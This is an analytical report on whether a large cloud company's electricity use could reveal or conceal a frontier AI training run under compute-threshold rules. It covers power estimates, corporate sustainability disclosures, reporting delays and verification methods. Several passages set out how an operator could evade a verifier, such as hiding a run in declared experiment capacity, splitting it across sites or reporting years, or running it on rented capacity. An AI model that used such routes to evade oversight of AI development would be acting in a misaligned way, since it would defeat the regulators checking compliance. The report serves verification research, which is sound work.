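# Can a Large Cloud Company's Electricity Use Hide an AI Training Run?

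## Why might electricity use reveal an AI training run?

Compute verification means checking from outside what a company's or country's AI computers have been doing. Governments have begun to attach legal duties to the amount of computing that goes into an AI model, and researchers have proposed international agreements that would cap it. Such rules need a verifier, an outside party that checks whether an operator (the company doing the computing) has reported its computing accurately. A verifier could use electricity consumption as one kind of evidence. Every arithmetic operation takes energy, so a company that performs an enormous number of them has to buy or generate a lot of electricity.

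Electricity use is hardest to check for signs of a training run at the companies that already use the most electricity. A hyperscaler is a company, such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon or Meta, that runs a very large, worldwide set of data centers. Its fleet is all of its data centers, and a facility is one site in the fleet with its own grid connection.

### Training and serving

The model behind a chatbot consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters. A training run is the continuous computation that produces them. For weeks or months, computers process one batch of data after another, measuring the errors in the model's predictions and adjusting the parameters slightly after each batch. Serving, also called inference, is running the finished model to answer users' requests, which leaves the parameters unchanged. Companies do both on accelerators, chips for AI computing such as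 Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs).

Training and serving load the chips differently. In training, thousands of accelerators compute at the same time, which takes a lot of power, and then exchange their results, which takes less. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calls this regular rise and fall, about once a second, the iteration cadence. Serving has no such shared rhythm because requests arrive when users send them. Chips also have more spare capacity when serving. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) assumes that AI servers run at 80% of their maximum computing intensity when training and, in 2030, at 20% when serving. These are model inputs, not meter readings. One alternative scenario raises the serving figure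 to 30%, and the report widens the training figure to a range of 75 to 85% because reliable data are lacking.

### Power, energy and capacity

Power is the rate at which equipment uses energy, so a facility that draws one megawatt (MW, a million watts) for an hour uses one megawatt-hour (MWh). The world's data centers used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, a million MWh each) in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's 2026 analysis *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That is an average draw of about 55 gigawatts (GW, a thousand MW each).

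A facility's provisioned power is the power its operator built and contracted for, its drawn power is what it uses at a given moment, and its headroom is the difference. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing, covers 96 AI data centers with a combined capacity of 19.6 GW. It puts their average consumption at typically 60 to 80% of capacity, because machines stand idle or need maintenance. Some operators reduce headroom through oversubscription, which means installing more equipment than the provisioned power could supply if all of it ran at its maximum at once.

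Some of a facility's power goes to things other than computing. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is the facility's total energy divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, so a PUE of 1.2 means that cooling, lighting and electrical losses add 20% to the computing energy. Cooling uses the most power on hot days, so peak PUE is higher than the yearly average. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a default peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and cites a yearly average of 1.09 for Google in 2025.

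Two formulas connect these quantities:

*facility power = number of chips × power per chip, with its share of the server × PUE*

*energy = power × time*

Suppose a company runs 5,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators, each rated at 700 watts. Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies that rating by 1.82 to include the processors, switches and storage around each chip, which gives about 1,270 watts per chip and 6.4 MW in total. With a PUE of 1.2, the facility would draw 7.6 MW and use about 5,500 MWh over thirty days. The real figure would be somewhat lower because the rating is a maximum. Newer equipment needs different multipliers. For Nvidia's GB200 systems, Epoch AI multiplies 1.53 for the rest of the server by 1.14 for other computing equipment and by a general peak PUE of 1.4, which gives 2.44 times the power of the GPUs alone.

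Computing is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 8-bit format that most large training runs use, so the 5,000 chips could do at most 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the thirty days. A real run would achieve only part of that, since the chips also spend time exchanging results.

Outsiders can also use the first formula in reverse. Epoch AI estimates the computing power of facilities from cooling equipment in satellite images, converts that into a number of chips, and expects 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. This method estimates a facility's capacity. It is harder to work out from electricity use how much the facility actually computed, because the energy an operation uses varies with the number format, the chip's voltage and where the data is held. *Can Power Draw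 Constrain Covert Compute* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) points out that the operator controls all three and that a meter outside the chip can't measure any of them.

### Where a verifier could read the electricity

The closest place to measure power is at the server or the rack, a cabinet about the size of a refrigerator. One Nvidia GB200 NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. A probe on a single accelerator's power cable can take ten million samples a second. Accelerators also report their own power about once a second through telemetry, the data that chips and servers provide about themselves. Measurements this close clearly show individual iterations but not the size of the job, because 72 chips computing in step could belong to a small experiment or to a run across a hundred thousand chips. To cover a whole facility, the verifier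 would need sensors on very many racks and an operator willing to allow them.

A meter on the facility's main input measures the combined power use of everything behind it, including cooling and unrelated jobs. Kimpson and colleagues expect that a meter which a verifier could realistically retrofit and secure would sample about ten times a second, a million times more slowly than the probe on the cable, and that the equipment in between would blur and dilute the signal. Much of the signal can still reach the meter, because a big job changes the power draw of thousands of chips at once. The IEA reports repeated swings in AI data centers of more than half the servers' rated capacity within a second. It attributes such swings to the use of models as well as to training, so a swing alone does not identify a training run. The batteries that operators install to absorb the swings may also flatten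 what the meter records.

The utility also records power use at this connection, but usually as averages over many minutes or an hour. These averages hide the one-second rhythm but still show how power use changes over the day. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) describe the pattern to look for in utility records as a high, continuous load with little difference between day and night. The records omit any power the site generates itself, and the omitted share may grow. The IEA expects that 15 to 27 GW of onsite gas generation may supply data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States.

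The last source is the company-wide annual total, which a hyperscaler may publish for its whole fleet. Reading it requires no special access, but it doesn't show when or where the company used the electricity. If a run doubled one facility's draw for three months, the total would combine that extra energy with the electricity used all year for web searches, stored video and the work of thousands of cloud customers.

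### Compute thresholds

Verifiers care about training runs in particular because lawmakers and treaty drafters have chosen to regulate training compute. A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a training run triggers a duty such as registration, reporting or an audit. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 temporarily required companies to report models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Some proposed agreements would go further. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four would forbid training above a set level, one at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. At their theoretical peak, the 5,000 H100s of the example would pass the lowest of these limits in little more than a day and the highest after about three years.

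Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, base much of their analysis on compute as a measure of danger, though they call this measure highly imperfect. Harm can also come from later adjustments to a finished model, or from running it. Training methods also become about three times as efficient each year, by the estimate they use, so a model with the same abilities needs less and less compute and can fall below a fixed limit. They keep the measure because it sometimes tracks danger, because much research and policy already centers on it, and because it lets them clearly categorize possible verification methods. They also note that the main training phase tends to need the most compute, which makes monitoring easier.

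### Power as a way to find data centers

If large training runs need large amounts of power, a verifier might detect them through their electricity use. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists energy monitoring among ten ways to detect unauthorized data centers and training runs. A state could obtain grid data through espionage or install devices that measure grid activity, then convert the energy that reaches a data center into an approximate number of FLOP. As a precedent, the paper cites researchers in economics who compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption to argue that the official figures were too high. Wasil and colleagues concede that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations, and that a determined state could mask a site's consumption.

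Scher and Thiergart think electricity use is too weak a signal to base a treaty on, and recommend that verifiers track AI chips from the factory onwards. A cluster of 5,000 H100s draws about 6 MW, as much as some 5,500 American homes. They cite an estimate that roughly 500 data centers worldwide already had capacity above 10 MW, so a site of this size would not stand out. Developers are also learning to train one model across distant sites, and twenty such clusters could together replace one building with 100,000 chips. Chips deliver about 1.6 times more computing per watt each year, so the same amount of computing needs less and less power. They also think power is the wrong thing to track, because most data centers did little AI work when Scher and Thiergart wrote, while fewer than twenty factories make the relevant chips.

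Later work largely supports the point about small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten find that a utility can see a steady 10 MW load, but that it blends in with those of smelters, chip factories, university campuses and the 137 cryptocurrency mines that American officials have identified. A 1 MW load resembles that of a large hospital or a cold-storage warehouse, and a 100 kW load is one among those of millions of commercial customers. They still think power records could supplement satellite images, since a building that looks ordinary from above may have an unusually high electricity bill. They judge that a facility of 100,000 H100s would be difficult to hide, though they do not rule one out. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that focusing on data centers may be enough for domestic regulation, because companies have less ability and motivation to cheat than states do.

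### A company whose chips are already known

All of that concerns the search for undeclared facilities. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this search from a second task, accounting for every use of the data centers already known. Verifying a hyperscaler involves the second task. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, for example, which has about 1,037 MW of computing equipment by Epoch AI's estimate, can be found without utility records.

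In the case studied here, the verifier knows the company, its sites, and the number and type of its accelerators. The operator gives an account of its computing, called the declared workload, in which the accelerators are serving users. The verifier wants to know whether some of them are also training a large model. Tracking chips does not settle this, because most chips that run AI can also train it, as the *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's paper notes on behalf of MIRI, the research institute where both worked on the paper. The facility's size, which made it impossible to hide, now helps the operator because a training run is surrounded by a gigawatt of legitimate activity.

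Complete knowledge of the sites is an assumption, and it would require a law or an agreement. Epoch AI estimates that its public database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79%, and notes that it is often secret which AI company rents which site.

An operator could support its declaration with telemetry and with logs from its scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines and records what ran where and for how long. But the operator controls the machines that write these records. An independent meter on the power feed avoids that problem, which is the main reason a verifier who does not trust the company would want to measure electricity. Baker and colleagues would combine such meters with a second check. Trusted computers would repeat some of the declared work, and the verifier would then test whether the declared jobs add up to the total that the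 meters imply. They say engineers still need to develop the sensors and the analysis.

Kimpson and colleagues treat the question as a statistical test of whether the facility is running its declared workload or has replaced serving with a training run. The test can miss a training run or accuse an honest company. The false-alarm rate is how often it reports training when there is none. At a rate of 1%, a verifier who judged every five minutes of the record separately would raise about three false alarms a day at each honest facility.

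## How much of a large cloud company's electricity does one frontier training run take?

A frontier training run is one of the largest of its time. In 2026, such a run probably uses about 5% of a Google-sized company's electricity while it lasts, and a little over 1% of the company's electricity for the whole year. The share during the run could reasonably be anywhere from 2% to 15%. Most of this range comes from uncertainty about the run, because outsiders know Google's electricity use fairly well.

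The two shares are related as follows:

*share of power = power of the run ÷ average power of the company*

*share of yearly energy = share of power × days of the run ÷ 365*

A 90-day run lasts about a quarter of a year, so its share of the company's yearly energy is about a quarter of its share of the company's power during the run. A verifier who reads meters during the run can therefore look for a larger share than an annual total would show.

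### How much power the largest runs draw

The most detailed public estimates come from *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by EPRI, a research institute for the electric power industry, and Epoch AI. It estimates the peak power of the largest 2025 training runs at 100 to 150 MW each, counting the servers and the rest of the data center, including cooling. The estimates are based on the hardware that developers disclose.

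The upper figure comes from xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, where the company trained Grok 3 and Grok 4 on at least 100,000 H100 GPUs. The site had a peak capacity of about 150 MW. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 about two years earlier on a cluster that drew 22 MW, roughly a seventh as much. In August 2025, EPRI thought it unlikely that any released model had needed substantially more power to train than Grok 3 or 4.

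Much smaller runs can also produce capable models. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 using around 3 MW of power, and the model matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B on benchmarks with about a tenth of the training compute. A run of that size would use less than a thousandth of Google's average power.

To forecast later runs, EPRI divides the growth in training compute by the two trends that hold power down, longer runs and more efficient chips:

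*growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in duration × growth in efficiency)*

Past trends give 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4), or about 2.3 times as much power each year. EPRI expects slightly faster growth because it doubts that runs can keep getting longer at the old pace. Chips and training methods improve so quickly that a run of more than 14 or 15 months would produce a worse model than one that started later and finished on the same day. EPRI assumes that compute grows 4.2 times a year, efficiency by 33 to 52% and duration by 10 to 20%. Power then grows 2.2 to 2.9 times a year, reaching 1 to 2 GW per run by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. Epoch AI cautions that the forecast does not model limits on power supply in detail, and that such growth may not be feasible, especially at the upper end.

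The forecast starts from about 100 MW in early 2025, so it implies 330 to 490 MW by the middle of 2026. Starting from Grok 3's 150 MW instead gives 490 to 740 MW. A reasonable central figure for a 2026 run is therefore 400 MW, though this is an extrapolation. The range runs from 150 MW, for a developer training at the scale of Grok 3, to 1 GW, for one already at the low end of the 2028 forecast. EPRI notes that developers generally don't publish when their runs start, so its data lag behind the runs in progress by at least several months.

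### How much energy 10²⁶ FLOP takes

A verifier who enforces a compute threshold starts from a number of FLOP and has to convert it into energy:

*energy = FLOP ÷ (FLOP per second per chip × utilization) × power per chip*

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's rated speed that a run achieves, and EPRI puts it at 30 to 40%. The rated speed depends on the number format. EPRI reports that developers trained most models up to 2025 in a 16-bit format, in which an H100 runs at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, half its 8-bit speed. EPRI uses about 1,500 watts of data center capacity per H100, close to the 1,524 watts per chip, including cooling, in the earlier example.

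With these inputs, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 250 to 330 billion H100-seconds and uses 0.10 to 0.14 TWh, about as much electricity as Google's data centers use in a day. A run at the strictest proposed treaty ceiling, 10²⁴ FLOP, would use as much as they do in about fifteen minutes, and a run at a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP would use as much as they do in about ten days.

Grok 3 provides a rough check. Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which converts to 0.42 to 0.56 TWh. Training may have lasted roughly 120 days, and a 150 MW site would use 0.43 TWh in that time. The two results agree, but they may not be independent, because an outsider would probably estimate Grok 3's FLOP from the same chips and number of days.

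Energy per FLOP is falling, and it is the least stable part of a verifier's conversion between computation and electricity. Nvidia's B200, the successor to the H100, does 62% more computing per watt, which lowers the energy for 10²⁶ FLOP to between 0.06 and 0.09 TWh. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit training could halve that on paper, though EPRI doubts that developers will get the full gain. Google also trains on its own TPUs, whose sixth generation is 67% more energy efficient than the previous one. A verifier who used H100 figures for a company with newer chips would therefore overestimate the energy of a run of known size and underestimate how much training a given amount of electricity could support.

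A training run of a given number of FLOP uses roughly the same energy whether it takes 90 days or 180, but it draws half as much power if it takes 180. Meta trained Llama 405B in 90 days, and OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 in 90 to 100 days. Falcon-180B had the longest disclosed run among recent large models, at 180 days.

### What the companies disclose

The table below lists the latest yearly electricity use of the four largest American hyperscalers. The last column gives average power, the year's energy divided by the hours in a year.

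| Company and period | Whole company | Data centers | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2025 | 43.6 TWh (disclosed) | about 42 TWh (disclosed) | 4.8 GW (data centers) |
| Microsoft, July 2024 to June 2025 | 37.0 TWh (disclosed) | 15.9 TWh at sites it owns (disclosed); all sites: no figure | 4.2 GW (whole company) |
| Meta, 2025 | 24.8 TWh (disclosed) | about 24 TWh (estimated) | 2.8 GW (whole company) |
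| Amazon, 2025 | no figure | no figure | no figure |

S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026) puts the electricity use of Google's data centers at 42 TWh, 38.4% more than in 2024. New Project Media's *Google's global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year* adds that data centers account for over 97% of the company's total. Both articles draw on Google's 2026 environmental report.

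Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report*, a separate document, supports these numbers. It lists 44.05 TWh of total energy for Alphabet, Google's parent company, in 2025. As expected, this is slightly higher than 43.6 TWh, because it includes fuel and natural gas as well as electricity. The accountants gave only limited assurance, a weaker form of checking than an audit, and the total leaves out part of the electricity at some data centers that Google leases.

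Microsoft's *2026 Environmental Data Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that the whole company used 37.03 TWh of electricity, including offices and both owned and leased data centers. The data centers Microsoft owns, which the fact sheet lists by location, add up to 15.9 TWh, and S&P Global (2026) likewise puts them at about 43% of the total. The fact sheet does not break down the other 21 TWh, which covers leased data centers, offices and everything else. The company-wide total averages 4.2 GW over the year, so 4.2 GW is an upper limit on the average power of Microsoft's data centers.

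Meta's electricity use rose 35% to 24.8 TWh in 2025, according to TechRadar's *'The path forward is complex'*. This is consistent with the 18.42 TWh for 2024 in Meta's *2025 Environmental Data Index* (2025). Data centers made up 97% of Meta's electricity use in 2020, and the estimate in the table assumes this share has not changed.

Amazon says renewable energy "matched" 100% of its electricity use in 2025, according to Techstrong's *Big Tech Was Green Until AI Needed a Few More Gigawatts* (2026), but Amazon's total use cannot be worked out from that percentage. The electricity use of a single site gives a lower limit on the total. Amazon's New Carlisle site, at its current size and running at the usual 60 to 80% of capacity, would use 5 to 7 TWh in a full year.

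### The share at Google, Microsoft and Meta

A 90-day run at 150 MW uses 0.32 TWh. That is 0.8% of the electricity Google's data centers used in 2025, and the run's power draw is 3% of their average. The table repeats the calculation for larger runs and for Microsoft and Meta, using company totals for those two and the data center figure for Google. Each cell gives the run's share of the year's energy, then its share of average power while it is running.

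| Run of 90 days | Energy | Google | Microsoft | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 MW | 0.32 TWh | 0.8% / 3% | 0.9% / 4% | 1.3% / 5% |
| 400 MW | 0.86 TWh | 2% / 8% | 2% / 9% | 3% / 14% |
| 1 GW | 2.16 TWh | 5% / 21% | 6% / 24% | 9% / 35% |

The central estimate for Google in 2026 adjusts the middle row in two ways. First, the electricity totals are for 2025, and Google has grown since. If its data centers' electricity use grows another 38% in 2026, it will average 6.6 GW, and a 400 MW run will take 6% of that instead of 8%. Second, 400 MW is the peak capacity the run needs, whereas a company's average power already reflects the hours when its machines are partly idle. If the run draws 80% of its capacity, as Lawrence Berkeley assumes for training, it uses 320 MW, or 5% of Google's average power and 1.2% of its energy for the year. With the same adjustments, a 150 MW run takes 2% of Google's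 average power. A 1 GW run takes 15% at full capacity and 12% at 80%.

The share depends most on the size of the run. Going from 150 MW to 1 GW multiplies it by almost seven, while the growth assumption changes it by about a quarter and the 80% assumption by a fifth. The share also depends on the company, since any given run is a larger part of Meta's load than of Google's.

The share also depends on which sites are counted. If a verifier could inspect only the data centers Microsoft owns, which used an average of 1.8 GW, a 400 MW run there would equal 22% of that average. Microsoft's largest location, in Boydton, Virginia, used 3.11 TWh in the year, an average of about 355 MW. Adding a 400 MW run to the existing work there would more than double the location's electricity use. Spreading the run over several locations would reduce the share at each one.

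The share is likely to rise, because EPRI expects the power of the largest runs to grow by a factor of 2.2 to 2.9 a year, while Google's electricity use grew by a factor of 1.4 in 2025. If Google kept up that pace, its data centers would average about 12.7 GW in 2028, and a run of 1 to 2 GW would take 8 to 16% of that. In 2030 they would average about 24 GW, and a run of 4 to 16 GW would take 16 to 66%. The 66% figure is hard to believe, because it would leave only a third of Google's electricity for search, video, cloud customers and every other AI model, and EPRI considers the higher growth rates less likely. But even 16% is about three times the central share for 2026. If EPRI's trend continues, a company will find it increasingly hard to fit its largest run inside its ordinary load.

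### The share of AI computing alone

Much of Google's electricity powers ordinary servers for search, storage and email, which could not handle a frontier training run. A verifier who could measure the accelerators' electricity use separately would compare the run with a much smaller total.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much AI computing capacity five large developers were using at the end of 2025. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power. Of the five, only OpenAI has published its power capacity over several years: 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Dividing the last figure by OpenAI's 1,743,000 H100-equivalents gives about 1,090 watts for each. This is less than an actual H100 needs because many of OpenAI's chips are newer and more efficient.

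The table compares each developer's capacity with two training runs. The first uses 100,000 H100s, like Grok 3's. The second is a 250 MW run, about the size of the largest runs at the end of 2025 on EPRI's trend. At OpenAI's ratio, 250 MW corresponds to about 229,000 H100-equivalents. The last column is only approximate for other developers because their chips differ.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 (90% range) | Run on 100,000 H100s | 250 MW run |
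|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 (1,251,000–2,185,000) | 6% | 13% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 (1,008,000–2,549,000) | 6% | 14% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 (842,000–1,717,000) | 8% | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 (606,000–1,638,000) | 10% | 23% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 (551,000–700,000) | 16% | 37% |

The 250 MW run takes 14% of the computing capacity of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, or between 9 and 23% given the uncertainty about that capacity. It takes 5% of the average power of all Google's data centers in 2025. Google also has accelerators for cloud customers and other AI products, and Epoch AI says its wide range for DeepMind reflects uncertainty about how Google divides them. The run's share of all Google's accelerators therefore probably lies between 5 and 14%. If a verifier knew which buildings or racks contained the accelerators and measured them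 separately, the run would be up to three times easier to notice.

These figures are for the end of 2025, and both the runs and the fleets have grown since. If OpenAI's capacity kept tripling every year, it reached about 3.3 GW by the middle of 2026, and a 400 MW run would take 12% of it. That is close to the 13% in the table, so OpenAI's fleet may have grown roughly as fast as the runs.

### Training, research and serving

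Developers also divide their AI computing between training, experiments and serving. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that each used roughly a third of AI power. Experiments are smaller research runs in which developers test ideas before committing to a large run.

The figures for OpenAI are broadly consistent with this. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and development, including training, and the other half to serve about a billion users. The research and development share was larger in 2024, but most of that year's research and development compute went to experiments and other research rather than the final training runs for released models. Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other developers. If the pattern held at OpenAI in 2025, final training runs took less than a quarter of its compute.

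The split matters to a verifier because it limits how much other work a run could displace. If a third of DeepMind's capacity was serving users at the end of 2025, that third came to about 528,000 H100-equivalents, and a 250 MW run would need about 43% of it. The run's share of the company's electricity looks small, but an operator who replaced serving with the run would have to move almost half of its users' requests to other chips or leave them unanswered. The operator could also hide the run in capacity declared for experiments. Because experiments are themselves smaller-scale training, a declaration that includes a lot of research would be harder to contradict than one that consists entirely of serving.

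How these proportions will change is uncertain. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, use more computing each time they run, and EPRI thinks they may shift demand toward serving. But reasoning models also need their own training, and a simplified model from Epoch AI suggests that developers should spend roughly equal amounts on training and serving.

### Developers with one or two campuses

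A training run takes a much larger share of a developer's electricity when most of the developer's computing is in one place. When xAI trained Grok 3, the run used essentially all of Colossus, so it accounted for nearly all the load at the site's meter. A verifier there would not need to separate the run from other work. The site's 150 MW load was 5% of the local utility's peak demand, and the same load would be 3% of Google's average power.

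This advantage shrinks as the developer grows. According to EPRI, Colossus has since doubled to 200,000 GPUs, which EPRI expected to draw 300 MW, so a second run of the same size would use half of the site's power. The white paper also describes OpenAI's planned 1.2 GW data center in Abilene, Texas. A 400 MW run would use a third of the power there and a fifth at the 2 GW campus that Amazon and Anthropic are planning. Reports suggest that a single run could use all of the 2 GW campus's chips, but Amazon may also use the campus to serve models or train smaller ones.

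A site's load may stay the same even when a run ends. Chips are expensive, so companies rarely let them sit idle, and EPRI expects large AI clusters to draw power fairly continuously as one kind of work replaces another. A verifier could conclude from a steady 150 MW load that the site is large enough for a run like Grok 3's, but would need other evidence of what the chips were doing.

The company that trains a model is also often not the one that pays for the electricity. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent computing from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, which specializes in renting out AI chips. An OpenAI run on Microsoft's machines would be part of Microsoft's electricity use. Large cloud companies can be tenants too. SpaceX now rents some of its data center capacity to Anthropic and Google, and if Google trained a model there, the run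 would use no electricity at Google's own sites.

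## Would the run show in sustainability reports or European energy filings?

A training run would almost certainly not show in a large cloud company's published electricity total. These totals come out once a year, at least six months after the year ends, and their annual growth is many times what a typical run uses. Figures for single locations come closer to revealing a run, and Microsoft and Meta publish some. European law requires nearly every large data center in the EU to report its energy use, but the public sees only national totals.

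The table compares the companies' disclosures with two European legal requirements. The Energy Efficiency Directive makes data center operators file yearly figures for each site. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, makes developers document the energy use of certain models.

| Disclosure | Period covered | When it appears | Electricity figures | Training separate from serving? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
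| Google, 2026 report | January to December 2025 | 30 June 2026 | Company total; all data centers together | No |
| Microsoft, 2026 fact sheet | July 2024 to June 2025 | 9 July 2026 | Company total; four world regions; 29 locations with data centers it owns | No |
| Meta, 2025 report | 2020 to 2024 | 12 September 2025 | Company total; individual facilities | No |
| Amazon, 2025 report | 2025 | 1 July 2026 | Growth in emissions from electricity | No |
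| EU data center filing | Previous calendar year | Due by 15 May; public only as sums | Each site, for the authorities | No |
| EU AI Act documentation | One model | On request from the authorities | Energy use of the model | Partly, for declared models |

### What the four companies publish

Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) covers calendar year 2025. Google gives one electricity figure for all its data centers and adds offices and other facilities to reach the company total. The report breaks down other quantities, such as water use and the share of carbon-free electricity, by site or region.

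Water use is a poor proxy for electricity use because cooling systems differ so much. Microsoft publishes both for its own locations. In the year to June 2025, its data centers in Quincy, Washington, withdrew 0.94 liters of water per kilowatt-hour, almost seventy times as much as its Dublin data centers, which withdrew 0.014 liters. A verifier who knew only a site's water use could misjudge its electricity use by far more than the size of any training run.

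Google's total also has no separate line for AI. In *Google’s exponential path to climate-wrecking digital bloat*, Joshi (2026), a critic of the company's climate record, had to guess AI's share of its electricity and tried 15, 25 and 50%. Google does report that a median text prompt to its Gemini models uses 0.24 watt-hours. Joshi calculated that at that rate, even the 15% share would require 74.6 billion prompts a day, about thirty times the 2.5 billion that ChatGPT reportedly received in 2025. Joshi attributes the gap to automatic summaries in search results, video generation and automated use by businesses, but training could also account for part of it. A verifier cannot use the median to calculate serving energy and then subtract it from the total to find training energy. Total serving energy depends on the mean prompt, and long reasoning tasks or prompts with images can use far more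 than the median.

Microsoft publishes more detail, and this year's report is the first in which it disclosed electricity use by location, according to Changemakr Asia's *Microsoft adjusts climate agenda as emissions leap*. Each location is a metropolitan area or a regional cluster, so one figure can combine several buildings. None of the sixteen numbered tables in Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026) separates AI from other computing or training from serving. The location figures cover only data centers that Microsoft owns, which use less than half of the company's electricity. They also exclude electricity used for commissioning, the testing of new equipment before normal operation. A verifier would need to know when commissioning ended at each building, since a new cluster might begin useful work around that time.

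Meta lists electricity use by facility for each year from 2020 to 2024 in its 2025 data index. The company's total for 2025 is also public.

Amazon is the hardest of the four to assess. Axios' *Amazon's AI expansion drives emissions to record high* (2026) describes Amazon's report as considerably shorter than Google's, with less discussion of environmental measures. The title of TechRadar's *Amazon reveals it used more energy than New Zealand in 2025* suggests a lower limit of 43.3 TWh, New Zealand's electricity use that year, if it compares electricity totals. Amazon would then have used at least about as much as Google. If the comparison includes fuel for Amazon's vans and aircraft, its electricity use could be lower.

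### Estimating electricity from emissions

Amazon's emissions from purchased electricity rose 34% in 2025, according to Trellis' *Amazon stays stubborn on net zero pledge*. Growth in these emissions can differ widely from growth in electricity use, because companies may calculate them from the power they contract to buy, including renewable energy certificates. Microsoft's emissions by this method rose more than tenfold in the year to June 2025, mainly because it stopped counting certificates bought separately from the electricity. Its electricity use rose 24%.

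Companies can also calculate emissions from the average pollution of the grids where they operate, which follows electricity use more closely. According to a chart note that a reader transcribed under the post, Joshi estimated Amazon's consumption by applying the growth in these emissions to the company's last known energy figure, from 2022. The reader put the estimate for 2025 at roughly 45 to 60 TWh.

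Microsoft publishes both its electricity use and its grid-based emissions, so its figures can be used to test this method. Scaling its 2022 electricity use by three years of growth in grid-based emissions gives an estimate of 34.2 TWh for the year to June 2025. The company used 37.0 TWh. The estimate is 2.8 TWh too low because Microsoft's grid electricity became cleaner on average, and that error is almost as much electricity as nine 90-day runs at 150 MW would use. The method is good enough to rank companies by size but far too rough to detect a training run.

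### How late the figures arrive

Google published its 2025 figures six months after the year ended, so the electricity for a 90-day run started on 1 January 2025 would have entered the public total 15 months after the run finished. Microsoft's *Responsibly building the AI future* (2026), which accompanied its latest report, appeared on 9 July 2026, more than a year after the reporting year closed. If Microsoft had started a 90-day run in July 2024, the run would have ended that September and its electricity would have entered the published total 21 months later. On the same schedule, electricity for a run started in July 2025 would not appear until July 2027.

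Meta released its 2025 report on 12 September 2025, more than eight months after the end of the year it covered. A verifier could use any of these reports to check a company's earlier declarations, but not to detect a run in time to stop it.

A run that crosses the end of a reporting year is also harder to see, because its energy is split between two annual totals. A 0.32 TWh run split evenly would add only 0.16 TWh to each.

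### A run compared with a year's growth

Google's data centers used 11.8 TWh more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, according to New Project Media. TechRadar's *Google's data centers using more power than ever before* gives 30.8 TWh for 2024, and applying the 38.4% growth that S&P Global reports gives the same increase. All of these numbers come from Google, so their agreement confirms the arithmetic but not Google's measurements.

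A 90-day run at 150 MW uses 0.32 TWh, or 2.7% of that increase. The next table gives the same comparison for larger runs and for Microsoft and Meta, whose electricity use grew by 7.2 and 6.4 TWh in their latest reported years.

| Run of 90 days | Share of Google's growth | Share of Microsoft's growth | Share of Meta's growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 MW (0.32 TWh) | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| 400 MW (0.86 TWh) | 7% | 12% | 14% |
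| 1 GW (2.16 TWh) | 18% | 30% | 34% |

These shares would matter less if outsiders could accurately predict a company's electricity use, because a run might then stand out as an unexplained excess. Google's electricity use has been hard to predict. It rose 27% in 2024 and 37% in 2025, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). An outsider who expected another 27% rise would have predicted 40.8 TWh for 2025, but the actual total was 43.6 TWh. The 2.8 TWh difference is more than the energy of three 400 MW runs. An outsider who expected the same increase as the year before, about 7 TWh, would have been 4.5 TWh too low.

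Microsoft has grown more steadily. Its electricity use rose 27% in the year to June 2024 and 24% in the year after. A forecast that assumed the same percentage growth in the second year would have been 0.7 TWh too high, and one that assumed the same increase in TWh would have been 0.9 TWh too low. A 400 MW run would use about as much electricity as these errors, so a verifier could not detect it. A 1 GW run would use more than twice as much and might stand out if it came on top of Microsoft's usual growth. Even then, the verifier would see only an unexplained increase, which a new group of customers or a new site could also cause.

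A training run that replaced other work would add less to the total, or nothing. If Microsoft would otherwise have filled the same chips with customers' jobs that drew the same power, its yearly electricity use would be the same with or without the run.

The figures are also less exact than they look, because some are estimates. According to Ernst & Young, Alphabet multiplies floor area by an average intensity where it has no bills or meter readings. Such an estimate could be far too low for a hall packed with accelerators. For data centers without direct measurements, Microsoft multiplies capacity by a coefficient, so its estimate would not change if it switched a building from serving to training.

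### Figures for single locations

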